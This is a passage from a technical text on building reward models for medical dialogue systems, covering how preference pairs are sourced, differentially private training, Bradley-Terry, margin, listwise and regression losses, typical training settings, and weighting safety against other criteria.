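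The assumed order must also be wrong for some questions. A hurried doctor may give a worse answer than GPT-4, and training on that pair teaches the reward model to prefer the worse answer. Two annotators scored answers from the finished dialogue model, but their scores didn't test the order used to train the reward model. A better test would use two answers in the same style, only one of which is medically correct.

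### Real replies paired with the wrong workflow

*Workflow-Guided Response Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Min, Sodhi and Ramakrishnan, 2023) avoids differences between writers by taking both sides of each pair from existing conversations. One of its datasets contains about 10,000 customer service conversations in which agents follow company procedures, such as verifying a customer's identity and checking the account before offering a new promotional code.

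The researchers split each conversation into blocks, each running from one recorded action to the next, and labelled each block with its step in the workflow. To make a preference pair for "verify identity", they used a block in which an agent verified identity as the preferred example and a block from a different step as the rejected one. The rejected block may be good customer service for a different step.

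A reward model can do well on such pairs by matching topics. For example, a block that mentions a name, an email address and an order number probably belongs to identity verification. The reward model doesn't have to learn whether the agent verified the customer properly, because the rejected examples don't include failed attempts at the right step. Min and colleagues also left out the earlier conversation, partly to keep the model focused on the block, so the model can't penalize an agent for requesting an email address the customer has already given.

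Min and colleagues compared the reward model's scores with the judgements of three annotators, who used the company's guidelines to judge whether samples of dialogue complied with the workflow. The correlation was between 0.21 and 0.41, depending on which system had produced the dialogue. They call this moderate, but it is weak for a model meant to stand in for human judgement.

The annotators gave the real agents' blocks an average compliance score of only 0.46 out of 1, although the training pairs treat those blocks as correct. They gave 0.35 to a dialogue system trained against the reward model. The reward model's scores did not reflect this difference, at 0.63 for the real agents and 0.64 for the trained system.

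### AMIE's mixed data

Google combined several of these methods for AMIE. According to *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, the developers used six sets of preference pairs to train a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Three sets are listed as rated by humans and three as rated by a language model.

| Material | Pairs | Authors of the two replies | How the better reply was chosen |
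|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 470 | AMIE and Gemini 1.5 Pro | A person compared them |
| Cardiology case management | 1,473 | AMIE and a human expert | The expert's counted as better by default |
| Breast cancer case management | 100 | AMIE and a human expert | The expert's counted as better by default |
| Dialogue replies | 2,184 | AMIE or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro scored both from 1 to 7 |
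| Explanations of medical exam answers | 191 | Med-PaLM 2 for both | Gemini 1.5 Pro scored both from 1 to 7 |
| Summaries of health records | 65 | Med-PaLM 2 for both | Gemini 1.5 Pro scored both from 1 to 7 |

A person's comparison of two replies decided the label in 470 of the 4,483 pairs, about a tenth. The human-rated sets contain 2,043 pairs, but in 1,573 of those the expert's answer was labeled as preferred by default, as the doctor's was in ChiMed-GPT.

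The cardiology experts wrote shorter and more specific recommendations than AMIE, so the developers rewrote AMIE's in the experts' style before training to keep the reward model from learning to favour terse answers. The rewriting may have left its own traces, since it changed only AMIE's recommendation in each pair. The paper describes no such step for the breast cancer cases.

The assumption that experts always write the better answer also becomes harder to defend as models improve. In the paper's own trial, specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning to be at least as good overall as that of 21 primary care physicians, and its treatment recommendations to be more precise. This suggests that someone should check which answer is better before labelling a pair. It doesn't show that the experts' answers in the training pairs were worse, because the trial used the finished system, which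 could consult clinical guidelines.

The AI-rated dialogue set has a different weakness. In some pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored its own reply against one from a smaller Gemini model, so it may have favoured its own style. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* looked for this bias in three newer models and found no consistent sign of it, which slightly reduces the concern.

Mixing the datasets should help, because a shortcut that works in one may fail in another. For example, recognising a human expert's style doesn't help in choosing between two explanations by Med-PaLM 2. However, the two sets in which one model wrote both replies make up less than 6% of the pairs.

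### Training on private conversations

Privacy limits the supply of medical data even when nobody has to rate it. A model can memorise rare details from a patient's conversation and later reveal them. Using a commercial model as the rater also means sending the conversation to another company. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* could not do this with its emergency room cases. One advantage of its smaller model is that a hospital can run it on a single graphics processor.

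*PrivMedChat* makes its pairs without clinicians or a commercial rater. The preferred reply is a physician's, from a public set of conversations with identifying details removed. For the rejected reply, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answers as a non-expert, with instructions to be brief and avoid a detailed diagnosis. The developer discards very short replies, refusals and pairs whose two replies are too similar in meaning. (The paper's pseudocode describes a different method, in which a language model picks the best and worst of several generated replies.)

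These pairs, like ChiMed-GPT's, could teach the reward model to recognise physicians' writing. The model could also learn to favour naming a disease over general caution, because the non-expert had instructions to stay general. That would be harmful when the right reply is to send the patient to hospital without guessing at the cause. Removing pairs with similar replies makes the contrast clearer, but it also removes cases where the only difference might have been a small medical detail.

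The developer then trains the reward model under differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can affect the result. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding or removing a record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 7$, the maximum factor is about 1,100. *PrivMedChat* tests values from 1 to 7 and sets $\delta$ to 0.00001.

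To hide the contribution of any single preference pair, the training algorithm calculates separately how each pair would change the weights. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes and adds random noise before updating the model. The developer uses the same method for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because both also use the patient conversations.

The guarantee protects one training example at a time, so a patient whose conversation supplied several examples gets less protection. According to the paper, the total $\varepsilon$ is the sum over the three training stages, but its accounting table gives each stage the full amount. A model labelled $\varepsilon = 7$ would therefore have a total of 21, which is a weaker guarantee.

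Privacy reduced accuracy most clearly on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe. The original model got 55.4% of 500 questions right. Fine-tuning without privacy raised this to 64.2%, and the full process without privacy reached 63.6%. With privacy, the full process reached 53.6–55.2%, so the gain from training disappeared.

The private models mostly answered "yes". At $\varepsilon = 7$, *PrivMedChat* was right on 95% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" but under 5% of those whose correct answer was "no". The original model already answered "yes" to almost everything, so the privacy noise seems to have kept training from correcting this bias, though the paper attributes the bias to the noise itself.

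Other results were more favourable. The private models' replies were about as similar to physicians' replies as the non-private models' replies were. A jury of three language models gave *PrivMedChat* an average score of 2.86, against 2.40 for ordinary fine-tuning, but the jury included no clinicians, so its scores have the same uncertainties as other AI ratings. Attempts to detect which conversations were in the training data were barely more accurate than guessing, even on the non-private models, so the main benefit of differential privacy in these experiments was the formal guarantee.

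These results don't separate the noise's effect on the reward model from its effect on fine-tuning. Accuracy on PubMedQA had already fallen to 53.4–55.4% when only the fine-tuning was private, before the reward model was used. Measuring the effect on the reward model would require training it with and without the noise, then comparing the two versions on pairs that physicians had judged.

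## From scores and rankings to a trained reward model

A developer who has collected judgements from physicians or a language model needs a reward model, a network that can score replies nobody has judged. The developer makes a small change to a language model's last layer and trains the model with a loss function, which measures how badly its scores fit the judgements. The choice of loss also determines how much of the information in the judgements the reward model uses.

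### The network

A language model splits text into tokens and computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each one. To write, it passes the latest hidden state through an output layer that gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. A reward model has a linear layer with one output in its place:

$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the last token of the reply, $w$ is a list of weights the same length as $h$, and $b$ is a constant. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. The old layer therefore has about 525 million weights and the new one about 4,000.

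Developers use the last token because most language models process text from left to right, so only the final hidden state can reflect the whole conversation and reply. For encoder models, which process text in both directions, the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a special summary token instead. Developers also fill out the shorter texts in a batch with blank tokens, so the example code in Lambert's book looks up the last real token before scoring.

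The new layer usually starts with random weights, so the scores are meaningless before training. Training adjusts this layer and usually the rest of the network, but nearly all of the reward model's knowledge of language or medicine comes from its backbone.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Raters who compare replies don't provide a target value for $r$. They only indicate which reply is better, so the developer needs a formula that links two scores to a choice. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each competitor, such as a sports team, a positive strength $p$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

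$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A team with strength 3 beats a team with strength 1 three times out of four. Since rewards can be negative, developers set each strength to $e^r$, which is always positive. Write $y_w$ for the better reply and $y_l$ for the worse one. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x, y_w)}$ gives

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

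where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training looks for weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product of all those probabilities into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise. Each pair then contributes

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

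The loss is 0.693 when the two rewards are equal and approaches zero as the better reply's reward rises above the other's. If the model ranks the replies in the wrong order, the loss grows roughly linearly with the gap. Each pair pushes the two rewards apart with a strength equal to one minus the probability in the formula, so pairs the model already ranks correctly with confidence have little effect.

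*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives this formula from one set of assumptions. Every reply has a fixed true value, each rater judges it with some personal bias, and the difference between a rater's biases on two replies follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, centred on zero. A normal distribution would give a slightly different formula, known as Thurstone's model. For medicine, the assumption that the curve is centred on zero matters more than its shape, because it rules out mistakes that most raters share.

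Reward modelling also has far fewer comparisons for each reply than a sports league has for each team. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public ranking of 130 chatbots based on 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In a typical preference dataset, each reply appears in only one comparison, which is not enough to estimate a separate strength for each reply. The method works because one network scores all the replies from their hidden states, so what it learns from one comparison carries over to similar replies.

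### A worked example

Suppose a physician scores four replies to the same patient on a scale of 1 to 7. Reply A gets 6, B and C each get 5, and D gets 2. Four replies make six pairs, but B and C are tied, so only five pairs have a better and a worse reply. Partway through training, the reward model assigns 1.2 to A, 0.7 to B, 0.9 to C and −0.8 to D.

| Better reply | Worse reply | Reward gap | Probability | Loss |
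|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 |
| A | C | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 |
| A | D | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| B | D | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |
| C | D | 1.7 | 0.846 | 0.168 |

The average loss is 0.305. The model orders all five pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%, but training will keep widening the gaps because the loss never reaches zero.

The comparisons of A with B and A with C make up two thirds of the total loss. The physician scored A only one point higher in each, and another physician might have reversed the order. The ordinary loss therefore trains the model most strongly on the pairs whose labels are least certain, unless the developer adds the strength of each preference to the loss.

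### Why pairs from one ranking aren't independent

A full ranking of $K$ replies gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, because each reply is paired with $K-1$ others and this counts every pair twice. The pairs are not independent, because if A beats B and B beats D, then A must also beat D. Four replies give six pairs, which could come out in 64 ways if they were independent, but only 24 rankings are possible. The pairs also share errors, so if the physician overlooked a dangerous mistake in A, all three pairs that contain A would carry a misleading label.

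Ouyang and colleagues found that the InstructGPT reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, since each reply could appear in up to eight different updates. They instead kept all the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses. The averaging stops a prompt with nine ranked replies (36 pairs) from counting six times as much as a prompt with four (6 pairs). Keeping the pairs together also saves computation because the network scores each reply once and reuses that score in every pair.

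For the same reason, counting pairs exaggerates the size of a dataset. If Zhongjing's raters produced 120,000 pairs, those pairs came from only 20,000 rankings. A developer should also split training and test data by conversation. Otherwise the reward model may be trained on response A against B and tested on A against D, which would inflate its measured accuracy.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a different source of rankings. Annotators sometimes edited the better reply to improve it, which gave three replies, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. An edited reply keeps much of the model's wording, so it should be harder to recognize as human-written than the replies that Polaris's nurses wrote from scratch.

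### What scores lose when they become pairs

Converting scores to pairs discards the size of the gap between replies, so A's one-point lead over B and its four-point lead over D produce the same kind of label. It also discards the absolute level of the scores. Scores of 5, 4, 4 and 1 would give the same five pairs as 6, 5, 5 and 2, and so would four dangerous replies ranked in the same order.

The tie between B and C also disappears in the example, so nothing in the loss pushes their rewards to be similar. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged their labelers to mark ties but then dropped them from training. A developer could keep the tie by counting it as half a win for each reply, which makes the loss smallest when the two rewards are equal.

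RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) tests for this weakness with 102 prompts that have several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the correct colours' scores should be closer to one another than to those of the wrong answers. The benchmark's top model overall, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, scored 81.2 on these prompts, while two others reached about 90. Medicine has many such cases, because two replies can give equally sound advice in different words.

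### Margin and scaled losses

A margin loss puts back the size of the gap. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a version in which the better reply has to win by a set amount $m$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the reply they chose. In one variant, the developers set the margin $m$ to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a negligible difference. If raters have scored each reply, $m$ can be the difference between the two scores.

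Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, proposed a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by $m$ instead:

$$L = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

This has the same effect as including a pair three times if the rater called one reply much better, and once if the rater called it slightly better. Applied to the worked example, with $m$ as the difference in the physician's scores, the three losses are:

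| Pair | Score difference | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.474 | 0.974 | 0.474 |
| A over C | 1 | 0.554 | 1.103 | 0.554 |
| A over D | 4 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.508 |
| B over D | 3 | 0.201 | 1.701 | 0.604 |
| C over D | 3 | 0.168 | 1.541 | 0.503 |

With the margin, the largest loss falls on A and D, the pair the model already separates best, because their reward gap of 2 is less than the required 4. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues worry that such a high loss on a correct prediction could push the model away from it. But the loss still pushes the rewards in the right direction, so the likelier problem is that training focuses on widening the gaps between easy pairs and neglects close ones. The scaled loss avoids this because it sets no minimum gap. It also penalises serious mistakes more. If the rater strongly preferred one reply ($m = 3$) and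 the model scores the other 3 points higher, the scaled loss is 9.1 and the margin loss is 6.0.

Margins depend on the units of the rating scale, which are unrelated to the units of the reward. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced a large dataset of AI ratings, trained a reward model on several datasets with different scales, so it scaled all margins to between 0 and 1 to keep training stable. It used a margin of 0 for datasets with rankings but no scores.

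The evidence for margins is mixed. In *Llama 2*, the margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear difference but pushed the scores towards two extremes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports removing the margin because the improvement shrank as more data was added. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained on fewer than 7,000 pairs, and their margin loss did no better overall than the ordinary one, so the Llama 3 result doesn't necessarily mean that margins are worth using on small specialist datasets.

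*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes setting the margin from the reward model's confidence, so people don't have to rate the strength of each preference. It reports better accuracy with this method. But the model's confidence can't replace a physician's knowledge that one of two similar replies contains a fatal dose.

### Listwise losses

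A developer can also treat a whole ranking as one observation. The Plackett–Luce model does this by building the ranking from the top. The probability that a reply comes first is $e^r$ for that reply divided by the sum of $e^r$ over all the replies, and the same rule then picks second place from those that remain:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward of the top-ranked reply, $r_2$ that of the next, and so on. Suppose the physician breaks the tie in C's favour, so the order is A, C, B, D. With the rewards from the example, A comes first with probability 0.403, C comes next with probability 0.500, and B comes before D with probability 0.818. The ranking therefore has a probability of 0.165, compared with 0.042 if all orders were equally likely. The loss is minus the logarithm of 0.165, or 1.80. With two replies, the formula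 reduces to Bradley–Terry. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) sets out this approach for RLHF, and Lambert notes that the developers of the early Starling models used it.

This loss counts each ranking once, but it still ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests it alongside a listwise loss that turns each score into a target share of the total. In the example the scores add up to 18, so A's target is 6/18, B's and C's are 5/18 each, and D's is 2/18. This preserves both the tie between B and C and the differences between scores, but the shares depend on where the scale starts. If the same scale ran from 0 to 6, A's target would be five times D's instead of three times.

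The researchers used these losses to train systems that book hotels, trains and restaurants. Their reward model scores each turn, and the sum of those scores must order whole conversations the same way the ranking does. The model can therefore give a high score to a useful early question that leads to a good outcome, which is hard to do when raters judge each turn separately, as Zhongjing's did.

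The main measure combined how often the system met the user's requests with how closely its wording matched real replies. A method that compared two conversations at a time scored 104.78. The score-based loss with three conversations reached 106.27, and the order-only loss with five reached 106.40. These gains are small, and an automatic version of the same measure had supplied the rankings for training, so the systems were trained to do well on the test itself. Feng and colleagues also asked ten people to rate replies from 50 turns, and the raters preferred the new system to the pairwise one.

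### Regression on the scores

Regression skips the pairs and trains the network to predict each score directly. The loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the rater's score $s$:

$$L = \big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2$$

This keeps all the information that the pairs lose. B and C have the same target, D's target is far below the others, and in a set of four dangerous replies, every target is low. The predicted scores are also on the raters' scale, so a developer can discard every reply with a predicted score below 3.

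However, regression requires raters to use the scale in the same way. A strict physician might give the four replies 4, 3, 3 and 1 and still rank them as the first physician did. Pairs from the two physicians would match exactly, but regression would treat the difference in scores as noise and aim for the average. The problem is worse when different people score different replies, because a strict physician's 4 for a good reply would rank below a lenient physician's 5 for a worse one.

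Differences in strictness explained little of the disagreement between physicians in HealthBench, but those physicians answered yes-or-no questions about specific criteria. An overall score from 1 to 7 leaves more room for each rater's scoring habits. Regression also needs raters to use the whole scale, and the average scores in *PulseMind* are close together, which suggests that raters may not do so.

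### Ratings and preferences on the same data

Until 2024 nobody had compared regression and Bradley–Terry models fairly in public, because datasets had either ratings or preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, collected both for the same general-purpose prompts and replies. Annotators rated each of two replies from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better reply and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both replies as invalid but couldn't call a tie.

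Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three still differed widely, and another 22% whose average rounded to no preference. This left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation. The annotators' weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise was inevitable because the researchers had removed disagreements, so the higher figure doesn't mean the annotators agreed well to begin with.

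The preferences contained information that the ratings lacked. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time.

The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 choices between two replies.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
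| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then ordinary Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then Bradley–Terry with a margin | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The last row comes from extending the change in weights from the regression model to the final model by about 50%.

Regression and scaled Bradley–Terry performed about equally well, and the researchers conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information in it. The smaller differences in the table are less certain, because with 2,985 questions, chance can move a score by about a point either way. All the scores are also probably a little high, because the researchers searched over many values for the extrapolation factor and, for each method, reported whichever of several saved versions did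 best on RewardBench itself.

In a follow-up experiment, they converted the helpfulness ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage. The score was 92.9, no better than regression alone, so the improvement to 93.7 from combining the two methods seems to come from the new information in the preferences rather than from training in two stages. The order also mattered, since regression after Bradley–Terry reached only 92.2.

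Filtering out pairs with widely differing judgements also seems to have helped, since keeping them lowered the best method's score from 93.7 to 92.7. In medicine, though, this filtering could remove the cases that most need an expert, such as a reply with a subtle error that only one of three physicians noticed.

Nobody has repeated this comparison with clinicians as raters. Still, a physician who has read two replies closely enough to score them needs only a few more seconds to say which is better and by how much. Collecting all three judgements takes little extra time and allows the loss function to be chosen later.

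### Why scores don't carry over between prompts

If the reward model in the worked example added 10 to all four rewards, every gap in the table would stay the same, and so would every probability and loss. In general, for any constant $c$,

$$\sigma\big((r(x, y_w) + c) - (r(x, y_l) + c)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The constant can differ from one prompt to the next, since both replies in a pair answer the same prompt. Training on such pairs therefore doesn't determine whether a good reply about a rash should score higher than a poor reply about chest pain. A single network can't shift its scores freely for every prompt, so scores may still end up somewhat comparable across prompts, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

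The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave rewards from −33.5 to about 2.7 on RewardBench, and a reply that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues therefore advise against using a Bradley–Terry model to filter data by a fixed threshold, and recommend regression instead. In a medical system, a rule such as "send any reply that scores above 2" likewise has no basis in the model's training, and the least dangerous of four dangerous replies may pass it.

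The missing constant matters less when the developer only compares replies to the same prompt. Best-of-N sampling picks the same reply whatever the constant is. In reinforcement learning, the policy can't choose its prompts, so the constant doesn't change which reply is best, though it can make training noisier. Ouyang and colleagues removed one overall constant by shifting the scores so that replies written by their labelers averaged zero.

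Doubling the rewards keeps the replies in the same order but changes every probability in the table, so the Bradley–Terry loss does fix the scale. Sun and colleagues point out that choosing the best reply requires only the right order. They propose the simpler alternative of training an ordinary classifier to tell winning replies from losing ones and using its output as the reward.

They also suggest having raters compare replies to different prompts, which would make scores comparable across prompts. Their theoretical analysis supports such comparisons. Raters could find them difficult in medicine, where they would have to decide whether one patient received better advice about a rash than another did about chest pain.

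### Typical settings

Reward models need little training compared with the language models they start from. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is usually between 1e-6 and 1e-5. The table gives the settings from four projects that trained on pairs or rankings. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Project | Training data | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
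| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 0.000009 | 1 | 64 prompts |
| *UltraFeedback* | Several preference datasets | 0.00001 | 1 | 512 pairs |
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | 6,766 pairs | 0.000001–0.000003 | 1 | 128 pairs |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.0000005–0.000005 | 1 | 64 pairs |

The last row comes from *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, in which Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models and searched for the best learning rate for each. With 6,766 pairs and batches of 128, one epoch is only about 53 updates. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that training a 70-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model took eight hours on a machine with eight H100 processors.

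A developer with less hardware can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method behind QLoRA, which IvyGPT's developers used. LoRA freezes each large matrix of weights $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, so that only $B$ and $A$ change in training. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices 16 numbers wide, LoRA trains about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. The developer still has to train the new output layer in full, because it starts from random values. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, often around 0.0001.

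### One epoch or more

Most developers stop after one epoch because they expect the reward model to start memorising its training pairs after that. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but that further epochs quickly worsened the validation loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also found that further epochs worsened the validation loss of their Bradley–Terry models and lowered their RewardBench scores. They trained their regression models for two epochs.

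Malik and colleagues dispute the rule. They trained many reward models with different settings and picked the best one for each of 18 combinations of backbone and data. Eight of those 18 had trained for two epochs. Several reward models trained for more than one epoch also worked well for training a policy. These results show that a second epoch is often harmless and sometimes useful, but not that it is generally better.

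Part of the dispute may come from what each team measured. Further training tends to spread the rewards out, which raises the loss on any pair the model has in the wrong order. If the model scores the wrong reply 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31, and at 2 points it is 2.13. On a pair in the right order, the same change lowers the loss by only 0.19. The validation loss can therefore rise while pairwise accuracy stays the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Bukharin and colleagues saw accuracy fall too.

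Researchers sometimes train for far more epochs when the dataset is small. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) trained a preference-based reward model for 30 epochs on 2,835 examples of answers to complex questions.

A medical developer can save the model at regular intervals and keep the version that does best on held-out pairs, but this requires enough pairs to tell the versions apart. ChiMed-GPT's 100 validation pairs would be too few. Even with HelpSteer2-Preference's 352 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of nearly five points, which could easily hide the effect of a second epoch.

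## Turning several criteria into one reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each reply, but raters judge several things. Suppose a physician scores two replies from 1 to 5 on Zhongjing's three dimensions:

| Reply | Safety | Professionalism | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |

Reply A might be clear and friendly but leave out a dangerous drug interaction, while reply B is clumsy but mentions it. A has the higher average score across the criteria, but a rater who puts safety first prefers B. A developer can resolve this conflict through the raters' instructions, a formula that combines separate scores, or a rubric that a language model checks.

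### One verdict from the rater

In the simplest design, raters weigh the criteria themselves and give one overall verdict, as Zhongjing's raters did with their priority list. The developer then trains the reward model on the resulting preference pairs with an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

A single preference label shows only which reply the rater preferred, even if that reply won on safety and lost on every other criterion. The reward model can learn that safety outweighs writing quality only from many pairs in which the two conflict. If the safer reply is usually also better written, the model may learn to reward good writing instead of safety. The developer also can't change the balance between criteria later without collecting new labels.

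In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested which criteria trained reward models had learned. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its final hidden state to predict a reply's rating on one criterion. No model ranked near the top on all six criteria. But the accuracies can be misleading. Five models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easier version of the test, which suggests that their classifiers gave nearly every reply the more common label.

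The researchers also trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 pairs each, then trained a policy against each one. For every criterion, the reward model's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate. But more data probably improved the reward models on all six criteria together, so this doesn't show that strengthening one criterion improves the policy on that criterion.

### A separate score for each criterion

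A reward model can instead have several outputs, one per criterion, which a weighted sum combines:

$$R(x, y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x, y)$$

Here $r_k$ is the predicted score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) trains a model of this kind by regression on five ratings: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It argues that a separate output for verbosity helps the model distinguish a reply's length from its quality. For reinforcement learning, it weights helpfulness at 0.65, correctness at 0.8 and coherence at 0.45, and leaves out complexity and verbosity.

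A developer can fit the weights to preference pairs that the reward model hasn't trained on. For each pair, let $d_k$ be the preferred reply's score on criterion $k$ minus the other reply's score. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

and the best weights are those that minimise the average of $-\log P$. This is logistic regression without a constant term. It has only one unknown per criterion, so a few hundred pairs may be enough.

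If the physician prefers B to A, the differences are 2 for safety and −2 for each of the other two criteria. With weights of one third each, the weighted sum is −0.67 and the formula gives B a 34% chance of being preferred. A step of gradient descent adds $\eta(1-P)d_k$ to each weight, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$, the safety weight rises to 0.47, the other two fall to 0.20, and B's chance becomes 53%. Other pairs change the weights differently, and the fit converges to the weights that best fit all the choices.

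The pairs should be new to the reward model because its scores are usually more accurate on replies it has trained on. Wang, Dong and colleagues chose their weights to separate better replies from worse ones in RewardBench, which was also their main test of accuracy. Accuracy measured there with those weights would be slightly too high, though three weights can't overfit 2,985 pairs by much.

Fitted weights reflect how raters actually chose, even when they departed from the developer's instructions. If physicians often overlook an unsafe dose, the fitted weight for safety will be too low. A developer may therefore prefer to set that weight by hand. In the example, B wins whenever safety has more than half of the total weight.

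### Putting safety strictly first

A weight of just over one half is enough for this pair but not for every pair, because under a strict priority order any advantage in safety must outweigh every possible disadvantage on the other criteria.

If all scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5, a weighted sum can preserve this order of priority. Give fluency a weight of 1. Two replies can differ by at most 4 points on fluency, so professionalism needs a weight of 5 for a one-point difference to outweigh any difference in fluency. Together, those two criteria can change the weighted sum by at most 24, so safety needs a weight of 25. With these weights, reply A gets 80 and reply B gets 118. Applying the same rule to Zhongjing's nine abilities would make the top weight 390,625 times the bottom one.

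Reward models predict scores on a continuous scale, so no single number can represent a strict order that puts safety first and uses fluency only to rank equally safe responses. Each safety score would need its own range of rewards to leave room for better and worse fluency, and the number line doesn't have enough non-overlapping ranges.

In practice, large weights amplify prediction errors. With a weight of 25, an error of 0.2 in predicted safety moves the reward by 5, which is more than the whole fluency scale. Among equally safe replies, differences in reward would mostly come from errors in the safety score. Large weights also cause problems when the reward is rescaled. Wang, Dong and colleagues divided their combined reward by its standard deviation before using PPO. With weights of 25, 5 and 1, that step would leave fluency with almost no influence.

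The developer may not want a strict order anyway. Under one, the smallest gain in safety would outweigh any loss of usefulness, so a policy could do well by sending every patient to hospital. A pass mark often makes more sense. The developer might give the same low reward to every reply that scores below 3 on safety and use a weighted sum for the rest. Reply A would then fail and B would pass. Errors in the safety score would matter mainly near the pass mark.

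### Criteria that hardly separate the replies

A weight has no effect when both replies get the same score. Coherence is the obvious candidate, because current language models rarely write incoherent text. The ratings published with HelpSteer2 show how much each criterion varies on its scale from 0 to 4:

| Criterion | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness | Rater agreement (weighted kappa) |
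|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

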